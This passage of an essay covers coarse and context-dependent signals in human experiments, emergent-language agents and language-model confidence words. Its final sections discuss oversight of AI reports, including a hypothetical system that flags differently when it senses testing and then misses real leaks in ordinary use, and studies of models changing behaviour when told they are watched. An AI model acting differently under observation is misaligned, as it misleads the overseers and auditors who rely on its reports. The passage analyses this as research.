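When the sender could see all the images and only their shapes ever differed, pairs tended to develop languages whose words relied heavily on the context. For example, they might use a single word for all stars. These pairs were almost always right from the first block of 32 rounds. As the context became less predictable, senders moved towards messages that conveyed both shape and colour, which a receiver could understand in isolation. Pairs did worse when the sender couldn't see the other images, and when the feature that mattered kept changing. But in all conditions they did clearly better than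 the 25 per cent expected by chance.

A word for all stars is coarse, but its meaning doesn't change with the context. The receiver uses the context to work out which star the sender means. The experiment therefore shows that people adjust how much they say depending on what the listener can see, but it doesn't test whether they will use the same word for different shapes on different occasions.

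Theory suggests that the senders could have managed with fewer words. The following table gives each image one of four words.

| | Blue | Grey | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Oval | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Square | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Blob | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The receiver always sees four images from a single row or column, and no word appears twice in any row or column. By the colouring rule, four words with fixed meanings are therefore enough in every condition, even if the sender can't see the context. But word 1 means "blue star, grey oval, red square or yellow blob", an unnatural meaning that people are unlikely to invent. The senders could invent as many words as they liked, and when the context was unpredictable they preferred longer messages that described what they saw.

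### Vague messages between people with different interests

The players in these experiments all wanted the same outcome as their partners. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) instead gave 96 subjects a reason to hide information and varied whether the subjects could use a vague message to do so. By "vague" they mean that a message names several states or none, which is closer to what this literature calls coarse.

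Two players, a leader and a follower, each decide whether to contribute to a joint project. The project's value is equally likely to be 0, 0.75 or 1.5, and only the leader knows it. The leader decides first, and the follower sees the decision. Contributing changes a player's own payoff by −40 points if the value is 0, by −10 if it is 0.75 and by +20 if it is 1.5. When the value isn't 0, contributing benefits the other player too. At 0.75, both players get 90 points if they both contribute and 40 if neither does, but each does best when only the other contributes.

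Without messages, the leader can get the follower to contribute by contributing at both 0.75 and 1.5. A follower who sees the leader contribute expects to gain (−10 + 20)/2 = 5 points by contributing too. But if the leader admits that the value is 0.75, the follower expects to lose 10 points by contributing and should stay out.

In one treatment the leader could only name a single value. When the value was 0.75, leaders lied more than 70 per cent of the time, and in 43 per cent of cases they contributed and claimed that it was 1.5. In another treatment they could name any combination of values or leave the message blank. The share who contributed and claimed 1.5 fell to 18 per cent, and many leaders sent a blank message or said "0.75 or 1.5" instead, apparently because they would rather be vague than lie.

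The vague message "0.75 or 1.5" should work only if leaders also use it when the value is 1.5, but they rarely did. When the value was 1.5, about three quarters of leaders contributed and said the value was 1.5. Leaders contributed and sent the vague message about five times as often when the value was 0.75 as when it was 1.5. A follower who understood this would have inferred that the value was probably 0.75 and not contributed, but 71 per cent of followers contributed after a leader had contributed and sent the message. They seem to have taken the words literally or ignored them.

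As a result, the messages made little difference to earnings. Players earned 87.3 per cent of the highest possible total without messages, 85.7 per cent with precise ones and 87.5 per cent when vague ones were available. Leaders revealed good news and hid bad news behind a vague phrase. In theory, listeners should infer the bad news from the phrase, but these listeners didn't, because they didn't consider what it usually meant.

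The experiment had only four independent groups per treatment, which limits what its tests can detect. For example, Serra-Garcia and colleagues report no significant difference between followers' responses to "0.75" and "1.5" when vague messages were available, although contribution rates after a contributing leader were 74 and 87 per cent. With four groups, the exact two-sided version of the test they used can't give a p-value below .125, however large the difference.

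Vague messages can also hide a conflict from the people involved. According to Lim and Wu, Agranov and Schotter (2012) showed that this helps people coordinate when openly acknowledging the conflict would stop them. An earlier version of that work compared words with no defined meaning, such as "x is high", with numerical ranges, such as "x is between 0 and 2". According to Serra-Garcia and colleagues, the two kinds of message worked about equally well when there were few undefined words, but players did worse when there were many, since they had to agree on what each one meant.

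In *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness*, Wood (2022) adds imprecise messages to a simplified version of Crawford and Sobel's game. Some senders are reluctant to tell an outright lie, and Wood argues that they use imprecise messages instead. This leaves fewer lies among the precise messages, so receivers can learn more from them. Crawford and Sobel's theory leaves out this benefit because it assumes that senders don't mind lying.

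By contrast, in a 1998 experiment by Andreas Blume and co-authors, which Serra-Garcia and colleagues also mention, players with conflicting interests conveyed slightly less information when they had three messages instead of two.

### "Likely" and the climate panel's scale

Outside the laboratory, many people use words for probability when making serious decisions. A probability can be any number from 0 to 1, but most speakers describe it with a handful of terms such as "unlikely", "possible" and "likely".

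How people interpret these words depends on how common the event normally is, which psychologists call its base rate. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base Rate Effects on the Interpretations of Probability and Frequency Expressions*, found that people gave "likely" a higher number when it described a more common event. For example, they thought snow in the mountains of North Carolina was more probable when it was called "likely" in December than when it was called "likely" in October. Base rates also influenced how professional weather forecasters, who use fixed numerical definitions of such words for rain, interpreted the same words in medical statements.

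Whether this is a mistake depends on what the speaker is reporting. Suppose a listener takes "likely" to mean that the speaker has evidence that triples the odds of the event. If the event normally happens half the time, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent. If it normally happens one time in ten, the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25 per cent. This calculation is right if the word describes only the new evidence. But if the speaker has already allowed for the base rate and means 75 per cent in both cases, the listener has counted the base rate twice, as Charlie did with Alice's message.

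The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tries to avoid this by giving each term a fixed range. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent, "unlikely" at most 33 per cent and "very unlikely" at most 10 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the scale doesn't divide up the probabilities as a code with coarse messages would. An outcome with a probability of 95 per cent, for example, is both "likely" and "very likely". A reader who assumes that the IPCC would have used the stronger term if it could will take "likely" to mean 66 to 90 per cent, which is narrower than the official definition.

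Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, asked members of the public in 24 countries what they thought the IPCC's statements meant. Respondents' estimates were generally closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" to mean something less probable and "very unlikely" something more probable. Some of this may come from the scale itself, because careless or confused answers about a term that means 90 to 100 per cent can be far too low but not far too high, which pulls the average down. But respondents came closer to the official meanings when each statement gave the numerical range next to the word, so at least part of the gap came from the words.

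Readers therefore may not use a definition that is published elsewhere in a report. Stating the range in the sentence itself makes the message longer, but it works for a reader who has never seen the scale and doesn't share the writer's view of what is normal.

### When listeners can learn the code

The people who did well with context-dependent words had the chance to learn them. The groups in Lim and Wu's experiment stayed together for 21 rounds, and the office pairs took most of their 20 rounds to reach their best times. A reader of a climate report sees "likely" once in a sentence and may never find out whether it means 70 per cent or 95. The followers who misread "0.75 or 1.5" had some chance to learn, since they played 21 rounds, but their partners changed and they saw that message only occasionally.

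Practice alone isn't enough, though. The groups with three options played as many rounds as those with two but did no better than a fixed cutoff would have. Practice also didn't help most of the pairs with two or three letters, even though they had 60 rounds and could see everything they needed to interpret a letter by its position. People seem to learn a rule that depends on context more easily when it leads to one of two actions than when they have to keep track of several meanings.

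None of these experiments has people play the sexton's game, with one lantern and a listener who can also see the tide and the roads. That game would test whether people change the meaning of a word when the context is irrelevant to the right action and no fixed code can do as well. In the experiment with shapes and colours, fixed meanings were always enough. In the hiring game, Bob had a reason to consider the context even without a shortage of words, because the context changed what Charlie should do.

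## Experiments with artificial agents

Researchers have had artificial agents play a game much like the sexton's, with a small vocabulary and a scene that both speaker and listener can see. Most of these agents are small neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and they start without any language. The experimenter can limit them to as few words as the theory requires and record every message.

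### How agents learn a code

The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) describes two common experimental designs. In a referential game, the receiver picks the target out of a collection. In a reconstruction game, the receiver has to rebuild the target from the message alone.

Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play a referential game in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*. In one version, ten agents communicate about photographs of celebrities' faces, using one word at a time.

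1. The program picks two agents at random, one to speak and one to listen. Both see the same ten faces, in different orders, and only the speaker knows which is the target.
2. The speaker scores how well each word fits each face. It favours words that fit the target much better than they fit the other nine, and sends one.
3. The listener chooses the face that the word fits best by its own scores.
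4. If the choice is right, the speaker adjusts its numbers to make that word more likely next time. If it is wrong, the speaker changes nothing and the program shows the listener the target. Either way, the listener adjusts its numbers so that the word fits the target better and so that it would be more likely to use the same word itself.

The agents share only the word and the result. After two million rounds with 100 words available, listeners chose correctly 97.4 per cent of the time on faces not used in training.

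The speaker picks words partly at random to try out alternatives. This doesn't conflict with Lipman's theorem on randomising, because these agents are still looking for a code.

A small vocabulary also makes agents more likely to agree on a code. In one variant, half of the agents only spoke and the other half only listened. When the speakers had ten words, two of them describing the same target in the same scene used the same word 80.5 per cent of the time. This fell to 18.5 per cent with 100 words and 6.1 per cent with 500. With many words available, each speaker can develop its own code, and the listeners learn them all.

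### Measuring whether meaning depends on context

A researcher who has recorded the messages can measure how much a message m reveals about the context c when the feature f is already known. This is the conditional mutual information,

I(m; c | f) = H(m | f) − H(m | f, c),

where H is the entropy in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the message for someone who knows only the feature, and the second is what remains once they also know the context. If the sender uses the same rule in every context, the two terms are equal and the measure is zero.

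The earlier examples give the following values. The last row assumes that the two kinds of occasion are equally common.

| Code | I(m; c \| f) | Do the features a word covers change with context? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse ticks "Fever" at the same temperature for everyone | 0 | no |
| Nurse's cutoff varies with age | .50 bits | yes |
| Sexton's code varies with the tide and roads | .33 bits | yes |
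| Sexton tosses a coin when the troops go by sea | 0 | no |
| "Mark Twain" on some occasions, "Samuel Clemens" on others | 1 bit | no |

Vagueness in Lipman's sense doesn't affect the measure, because a coin toss adds equally to both terms. But synonyms do raise it, as the last row shows, so a high value doesn't prove that meanings vary. A value near zero is still good evidence that they are fixed.

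Estimates from a limited number of messages are rarely exactly zero, so researchers need a threshold, such as .01 bits, below which they treat the code as independent of context. A code below this threshold can still depend somewhat on context. For example, if the nurse ticked the box for 58 per cent of newborns and 42 per cent of adults with temperatures between 38 and 40 °C, and treated newborns and adults alike at all other temperatures, the measure would be about .009 bits.

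### Few words and a shared scene

In 2024, Kristina Kobrock and co-authors trained pairs of agents to communicate about concepts ranging from specific ones, such as "small blue circle", to general ones, such as "circle". In one version the speaker could see the objects that the listener had to tell apart from the target, and in another it couldn't. Only speakers that could see this context adapted their messages to it, although they weren't specifically rewarded for doing so. Like the people who used one word for all stars, they gave less detail when the context made it unnecessary. Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues studied how a shared vocabulary might develop from such exchanges, using a training objective that combines success at the task with general limits on communication.

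Those studies show that agents use context, but not that a shortage of words makes them do so. In *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints*, Główka, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2023) looked for the conditions that produce context-dependent signals in a variant of Lewis's game. They found that pressure to keep the vocabulary small was sufficient, and that the sender alone can use the limits that the surroundings place on the receiver's choice. In the hotel example, if the bar is shut at breakfast, a guest can use one ring for both tea and beer even if the waiter never considers the time.

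Toquebiau and colleagues tested the theory more precisely by varying the number of words from 2 to 500. In their experiment, the target face is the feature and the other nine faces are the context. Both agents see the context, and it doesn't change which face is correct. The theory therefore predicts that agents with few words will do better if they let meanings vary with the context.

To see how well they could do with fixed meanings, suppose each of K words always covers the same group of faces. The listener sees which faces in the scene belong to the group that the speaker names, and has to guess among them. For each group present in the scene, the listener can be right about only one face. The success rate is therefore the expected number of groups present, divided by ten. If the faces are drawn at random from a large collection, it is highest when the groups are equally common:

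best success with fixed meanings = K · [1 − (1 − 1/K)¹⁰] / 10.

If meanings can vary with the scene, K words can distinguish up to K of the ten faces, so the limit is K/10, or 1 with ten or more words.

| Words available | Best with fixed meanings | Best if meanings vary | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 20% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 100% | 76.1% |
| 50 | 91.5% | 100% | above 96% |

With two words, agents can gain almost nothing by varying the words' meanings, and they came close to the limit. With ten words, they did 11 points better than any fixed code could, so the word a speaker used for a face must have depended on the other faces in the scene. This is the clearest evidence that artificial agents let meanings vary with context when words are scarce, although they achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

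Any two faces can appear together, so the colouring rule implies that agents using words with fixed meanings would need a separate word for every face to succeed every time.

Like "the tall one", each of the agents' words has a fixed scale but refers to whichever face in the scene is highest on it. One word went with smiling, young and blond faces, and another with men who had grey hair. A slightly blond man might get the first word among dark-haired men and a different one among blonder people. The listener at the airport interpreted "tall" the same way when he approached the tallest person, but the speaker there, unlike the agents, couldn't see the other travellers.

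This also explains why ten words weren't enough for perfect success. Each word leads the listener to one face, and two words may lead to the same one. The listener can't identify a face that doesn't rank highest for any word. As the vocabulary grows, fewer faces are left out. If each of 33 words led to one of the ten faces at random, about 97 per cent of faces would have at least one word.

The agents settled on about that many words. Whenever they had more than 35 available, 31 to 35 of them made up 95 per cent of use, and success stayed above 96 per cent. A fixed code that used its words so unevenly could succeed at most about 89 per cent of the time, so the agents were still varying meanings with the scene. With 500 words they had little need to, since a fixed code that used all of them equally could have reached 99 per cent. A shortage of words makes context-dependent meanings useful,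 but agents may adopt them even when they have enough words.

People may behave differently from artificial agents. In *The evolution of ambiguity in sender—receiver signaling games*, simulated agents were as likely to develop ambiguous codes as unambiguous ones, but pairs of people playing the same game in a laboratory clearly preferred unambiguous codes. The game had enough signals for either kind of code to work perfectly, so this result doesn't show what people would do with too few.

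Toquebiau and colleagues also trained speakers that chose words by how well they fitted the target, without comparing it with the other faces. With 100 words, the listeners were right only 38 per cent of the time on average, and results varied widely from run to run. With photographs of everyday scenes, the figure was 9.7 per cent, no better than guessing. A fixed code with 100 words could in principle reach 95.6 per cent on random sets of ten, so these speakers did badly because they didn't learn a good code.

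The researchers designed the successful agents to compare the target with the rest of the scene when choosing words. The agents learned what the words meant and how to use them together, but their dependence on context comes partly from this design.

### Messages about the sender's own state

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes an experiment on the opposite case, where the receiver can't see the context and doesn't need it. Two agents each have a private state, one of three (a "feature" in Lim and Wu's sense), and a private context, one of six. At each of ten steps, each agent sends one of seven signals, including silence. It also chooses two actions, one that depends on its own state and one that depends on its partner's.

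If the partner's state is s, the agent's own context is c and the step is t, the right action for the partner's state is the remainder when s + c + t is divided by 3. An agent therefore needs its own context, which it already knows, but not its partner's. By Lipman's second theorem, a sender can ignore a context of this kind without loss.

The agents' codes fit this prediction. Agents chose the right action for their partner's state 91.1 per cent of the time with messages and 33.3 per cent of the time, the chance rate, without them. A message carried far more information about the sender's state than about the receiver's. Wu and Xiao require I(m; c | f) to be approximately zero, and conclude that the encoding rule is the same in every context. They support this by testing the agents in three contexts not used in training. Messages were still mainly about the sender's state, and the receiver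 could still infer that state from them, but its actions were nearly random because it had never learned what those contexts required.

The test with new contexts is indirect, because a message can be mainly about the sender's state and still vary somewhat with the context. More importantly, the experiment doesn't test a shortage of signals. Each agent has seven signals and only has to report which of three states it is in. Wu and Xiao call the channel narrow because the two agents' states have nine combinations. The result shows that agents can keep meanings fixed when they have spare signals and the context is irrelevant to the receiver. It doesn't show that they would do so with two signals, or if the sender's context changed the receiver's best action.

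Wu and Xiao study whether agents can develop messages about themselves, and whether agents respond when a copy of their own message comes back altered. The results aren't evidence that the agents are conscious, and Wu and Xiao don't claim this.

The experiment also shows that a code helps receivers little if they were not trained with the sender. When Wu and Xiao combined senders and receivers from different training runs, messages improved accuracy by only .001 on average, and in 51 of 90 combinations the receivers would have done better ignoring them. In Blume's terms, these receivers misunderstood the messages instead of failing to understand them.

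### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on human languages, so two of them don't develop a code from scratch. Most experiments on how they communicate in games let them write freely. These experiments show whether models act on messages, but not how they communicate when there are fewer messages than states.

Free conversation doesn't reliably help language models coordinate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), copies of GPT-4o played games against each other, as did copies of Llama 4 Maverick. One game was the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's choices came to match more often without messages than with them, even though a short conversation could settle the choice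 and its English messages averaged about 500 characters. Results differed between English, Arabic and Vietnamese, and the wide margins of error make small differences hard to interpret.

The same group then replaced the words with numbers. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), each agent had to send exactly ten numbers of up to three digits, with no agreed meaning, before choosing whether to cooperate. Four models played four games. To check whether the content of the numbers mattered, the researchers also ran versions in which a program supplied random numbers.

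Models that were told to communicate kept reusing a small set of numbers, many of them taken from the game's payoffs, and this set usually shrank with repetition. In single-round games, receivers' choices depended on the numbers when another model had produced them, but not when the program had. In repeated games, their choices depended on random numbers no more than expected by chance. Receivers therefore respond to something in the messages.

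A receiver may respond to a message without understanding it. For example, a number that matches a payoff may simply draw the receiver's attention to that payoff. The effects of messages on cooperation varied between models, though messages tended to reduce it when at least one agent had instructions to be selfish. In theory, messages shouldn't matter in one of the games, the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the other does.

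Each message in the experiment had to consist of ten numbers of up to three digits, which still allowed about 10³⁰ different messages. The only things an agent knew that its partner didn't were its own plans and its assigned personality, which was either cooperative or selfish. There was no outside fact to report, so nobody can say whether a receiver interpreted a message correctly.

People do respond to what a language model writes. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-5.2. A chat before the first round raised the share of rounds in which people cooperated from 49 to 84 per cent. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point more. The model nearly always began by cooperating and was rarely the first to stop, so its partners had little reason to doubt it. Again, both sides could write whatever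 they liked.

Other experiments give language models a target to identify. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), two models use an artificial language to pick out one item from five, switching roles after each turn. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) is closer to the question of context. Its speaker and listener see the same images and a record of all their earlier turns, and each image is the target once per block of turns. As the title indicates, models form conventions when training accounts for both success and the cost of messages. However, this speaker can always write a longer description, as could the office pairs who came to say just "PowerPoint".

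### What nobody seems to have tested

No published experiment seems to have given language models fewer messages than there are states to report, so it is unknown whether a shortage of words would lead them to develop a context-dependent code, or how well they would interpret one. The experiment with faces answers this question only for small networks that were trained over millions of rounds and had a built-in comparison between the target and the scene.

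None of the experiments with small networks tests the nurse's problem either, in which the right decision depends on a context that only the sender knows, so their results can't be compared with Lim and Wu's results for people.

Both earlier examples would make simple tests. Two models could play the nurse and the doctor, with a single box to tick. If the doctor doesn't know the patient's age, a success rate above 75 per cent would show that the nurse was varying her cutoff. In the sexton's game, where both players see the tide and the roads, the corresponding limit for a fixed code is 83 per cent.

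The label on the box could affect language models more than networks that start without words. Such networks don't initially associate a signal with any particular meaning, but a language model already associates "Fever" with certain temperatures. If the doctor also knew the patient's age, a model playing the doctor might adjust for it a second time, as many of Lim and Wu's subjects did. Running the test with "Fever", "Please come" and a meaningless symbol as labels would show how much of any failure came from the ordinary meaning of "Fever".

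## Reports by deployed AI systems in settings they do not name

AI systems can write long reports, but people often act on a single word in them. A monitoring system either flags a case or doesn't. A code review tool labels a bug "low", "medium" or "high". A chatbot calls its answer "likely", and a software agent, which carries out a task in several steps, finishes with "done".

A language model could write any sentence instead, so something else must keep these messages short. Sometimes it is the format, as with the nurse's form, where the software that receives the report has room only for a flag. Sometimes it is the reader's limited attention, since someone with five hundred reports to get through will look at the label and skip the paragraph below it. And sometimes people have no word for what the model has detected. The remedy depends on the cause, because a new word doesn't help a reader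 whose screen shows only a flag.

### One flag for two kinds of building

Suppose an AI system watches for water leaks in archives and car parks. It rates the severity of each leak between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. Half of the leaks are in archives. Staff in a control room see a list of leaks, some of them flagged, but they don't see the severity or the kind of building. Someone should go to an archive if the severity is above 40, but to a car park only if it is above 80.

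If the system uses the same cutoff x everywhere, somewhere between 40 and 80, it fails to flag archive leaks between 40 and x and needlessly flags car park leaks between x and 80. The share of mistakes is

½ · (x − 40)/100 + ½ · (80 − x)/100 = 20%,

whatever x is. The control room is therefore right 80 per cent of the time. If the system flags archive leaks above 40 and car park leaks above 80, the control room is always right.

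This is the nurse's problem with different numbers, and here too varying the cutoff gains little if one context is rare.

Now suppose that someone should go whenever the severity is above 60, in either kind of building. A fixed cutoff of 60 would always be right. But the system might still flag leaks above 40 in archives and above 80 in car parks, perhaps because the people who labelled its training examples worried more about old documents. The control room would then send someone unnecessarily to archive leaks between 40 and 60, and ignore car park leaks between 60 and 80 that need a visit. The control room's accuracy would fall from 100 to 80 per cent. Unlike the gain in the first case, this loss is the same whatever share of the leaks is in archives.

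### What an auditor can check

Suppose an auditor later finds an unflagged leak with a severity of 60. If the right threshold is 40 for an archive and 80 for a car park, the missing flag is false for the archive but correct for the car park. An auditor who knows the severity but not the building can't tell whether the missing flag was correct.

Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, prove a general version of this point. They consider a guard that must accept or reject an AI system's proposed step based on limited observations. A sound guard accepts a step only if the step would be acceptable in every situation consistent with those observations. It can accept all acceptable steps and no others only if situations that look the same to it always require the same decision. An archive and a car park, each with a leak of 60, look the same to the auditor but require different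 decisions.

An auditor who applied this rule strictly would accept flags above 80 and missing flags below 40, and reject everything in between. The auditor would therefore reject the reports on 40 per cent of all leaks, including every honest report in that range.

The auditor can learn more from many reports. If half of the leaks are in archives, about half of those with a severity of 60 should have a flag, so the auditor would notice a system that never flagged them. But a system that flagged the car parks and ignored the archives would also flag about half, and would be wrong every time. Totals can therefore expose some bad rules but can't show that any single report is honest.

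A report of "done" can similarly mislead if it omits the time it refers to. In Alglave and Cousot's main example, an agent helping Oma renew her passport checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The message is still true of the draft the agent checked, but anyone who applies it to the new draft is relying on an outdated check. A version number or the time of the check would reveal the problem. Alglave and Cousot work out the logic of such cases, but they don't measure how often real agents leave outdated reports.

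### What confidence words mean

Researchers have measured much more about the words models use for confidence. When asked directly, models interpret these words roughly as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models turn eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers from 0 to 100. The models put the expressions in the same order as people. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people, though people disagree widely about that word. The models' numbers were also more symmetrical, with "likely" and "unlikely" adding up to about 96, compared with 85 for people.

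The models saw each word with no event attached, so this experiment couldn't show any effect of context. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Catarina Belém and co-authors in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement they rated as true. This effect was much larger in models than in people.

A model can also interpret a phrase in the usual way and still use it differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, estimated the probability each phrase conveyed from whether the answers containing it were correct. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the estimate for "very likely" was .355, compared with .853 in studies of how people interpret the phrase. GPT-4o was one of the 19 models that ranked the phrases correctly when asked.

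The values for individual expressions need some caution. "Likely" has a value of exactly 0, which, taken literally, would mean that GPT-4o was wrong every time it wrote the word. "Absolutely certain" has a value of exactly 1, and "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all have a value of .355. The training data included only 300 questions from each dataset, so rarer expressions must have had few examples. The values are probably better evidence that GPT-4o's usage differs from people's than of how often it is right when it uses a particular word.

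Whether a word indicates the same accuracy on different tasks matters more here, because the task is often a context that the word doesn't name. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured how often seven models were right when they used each expression on seven sets of questions. Predictions based on these rates were off by an average of 8.2 percentage points for new questions from the same set and 17.7 points for questions from a different one. The accuracy of answers containing a given word mostly rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the whole set. One explanation is that models hedge about as much on easy questions as on hard ones, so answers marked "fairly certain" are less often right when the questions are hard.

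Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They measured each model's consistency rather than its accuracy, by having it answer the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the original statement. For GPT-5, the typical gap between the confidence they expected from an uncertainty marker and the confidence they measured was .11 within a task and .26 across tasks.

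For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap grew only from .08 to .12, but the confidence behind its words also differed very little from one word to another. A vocabulary can be stable because its words all convey almost the same thing, and such a vocabulary doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check.

These averages don't prove that "likely" changes its meaning from task to task. Suppose a model always says "likely" when its confidence is between .6 and .9. Most of those answers might be close to .9 in an easy task and close to .6 in a hard one. The average confidence behind the word would then shift by almost .3, although the rule never changed. The average behind any coarse message with fixed boundaries can shift in this way when the states it covers become more or less common.

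The order of the words is a better test, because if each word covered a fixed range of confidence and the ranges didn't overlap, the averages could move but the order would stay the same. Liu and Cohan found fairly stable rankings for most models, but much of this stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. When they left out statements without a hedge, the average correlation between the rankings in different tasks fell from .86 to .39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from .88 to .27 for Qwen3-32B, though it didn't fall for one small model. Some of the disorder may come from near-synonyms and from words that appeared only ten times or so. Still, the drop suggests that many models don't have a fixed scale of hedges.

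Models may do better when they have a fixed list of words and a probability to describe. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), nine models saw 100 simulated estimates of a probability and had to choose one of seven expressions, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The estimates supposedly concerned floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants or the northern lights. A score of 1 meant a model used all seven expressions and always gave the stronger ones to higher probabilities.

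GPT-5.4 scored .96. It used one word for each level of probability, and the subject hardly affected which word it chose. In theory, this kind of code, with coarse words and sharp boundaries, is the best one when the context doesn't matter. The next best model scored .78. For most of the others, the choice of words also varied with the subject, in no consistent direction.

The models also had to describe how certain each estimate was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". No model scored above .40, and all of them kept to moderate expressions such as "somewhat certain". These scores overstate the failure, because the formula that generated the estimates gave even the most scattered ones a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. A model therefore had little reason to call anything "completely uncertain". When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the words against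 the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's result rose from .37 to .57.

A model that always uses the same expression for the same probability could still be misunderstood. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people take an expression to mean a higher probability when the outcome is more serious, even if that outcome is no more common. Readers would then take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability in a warning about a fatal drug reaction than in a forecast of the northern lights.

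None of these studies gave a model a reason to vary its words, because the correct description of a 30 per cent chance didn't depend on what the reader would do about it. They show how consistently models use words when consistency is desirable, but not whether a model that could only flag or not flag would use different cutoffs for archives and car parks.

### Unusual words and new ones

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read this text to check what the model is doing. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported unusual word use in such text. An oddly used word can mislead readers, but it may have one stable meaning that they don't know, so the odd use alone isn't evidence that its meaning varies with context. To test whether the meaning varies, a researcher would have to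 compare many uses of the word in situations that differ only in context.

A small experiment shows that a word can consistently affect models in a way people wouldn't expect. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught Google's Gemma model an invented word that made it answer in a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms, it suggested "lack", among other words. They then asked an unmodified copy of the model for "a lack answer", and its answers shrank from an average of 43 sentences to 16. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the invented word, shortened its answers even more, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

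In Blume's terms, a person would misunderstand "lack" when it is used in this sense, because the word is familiar and nothing signals the different meaning. But the researchers put the word in a request and measured the response. They didn't find a model using it that way in its own reasoning, so the experiment makes a private vocabulary in that reasoning more plausible but doesn't show that one exists.

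The method comes from a position paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a familiar label such as "sentiment" may not fit what a model has learned. They propose inventing words for concepts that only one side has. To teach a model a new word, they add it to the model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent it, until requests containing the word produce the desired kind of answer. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

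One of the invented words is used to request variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen number. Its guesses varied much more when the request included the new word.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description in existing words may be able to express any new concept, but they say it could be too cumbersome to use, as if one had to define "house" every time one mentioned a house. Their argument, like Suzuki's, is about effort, and it doesn't show that anything is impossible to express.

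The later experiments give the objection some support. Across seven simple concepts, such as short answers or flattery, the invented words moved Gemma's behaviour 92 per cent of the way to the target on average. When the researchers replaced each word with the model's own description of it in ordinary English, the figure fell to 83 per cent. For one concept, frequent use of the word "like", it was only 32 per cent with the description. But people chose these concepts and already had names for them, so the comparison provides little evidence about concepts that only a machine has.

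A more basic difficulty for reports is that the models can respond to the new words but can't yet write them. So far the method gives people more ways to instruct a model but doesn't help those who read its flags. The control room also doesn't need new words, because "archive" and "car park" would be enough if they appeared on the screen.

### Reports that change under observation

A report also usually leaves out whether anyone is watching. For *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates on whether AI has consciousness, each between four copies of GPT-5.2, and varied the instructions only in the information they gave about observers. They measured vocabulary variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and calculated how much this ratio changed between the first and last rounds.

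| What the instructions said | Increase in variety |
|---|---|
| People are monitoring and evaluating you (two versions) | 24.9% and 24.2% |
| An automated AI system is monitoring you | 22.2% |
| Researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% |

The conditions differed statistically significantly overall (p = .031). Message length varied more clearly, and the models wrote the longest messages for the audience that wasn't evaluating them.

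These results concern style. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo didn't check whether the models became more or less truthful, and a debate about consciousness has no agreed answers to check against. They told the models about the observers, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can work out for itself that someone is watching, and the title overstates the result. They also describe the AI-monitor condition inconsistently, in one place as monitoring by a machine and in another as a reworded version of the unmonitored condition.

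The leak example shows what could go wrong if observation affected flags as well as style, though this is an inference because the debates contained no flags. Suppose the right cutoff is always 60, but a system flags at 40 when it has signs that it is being tested and at 80 otherwise. The testers would see some false alarms and no missed leaks, and conclude that the system was too cautious. In ordinary use it would miss every leak between 60 and 80, a fifth of the total. Observation doesn't change what the control room should do, so by Lipman's second theorem a system that shared the control room's aims could ignore it without loss. If a system's cutoff depended on observation, the cause might be a conflict of interest or an accident of training.

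### Remedies and what they cost

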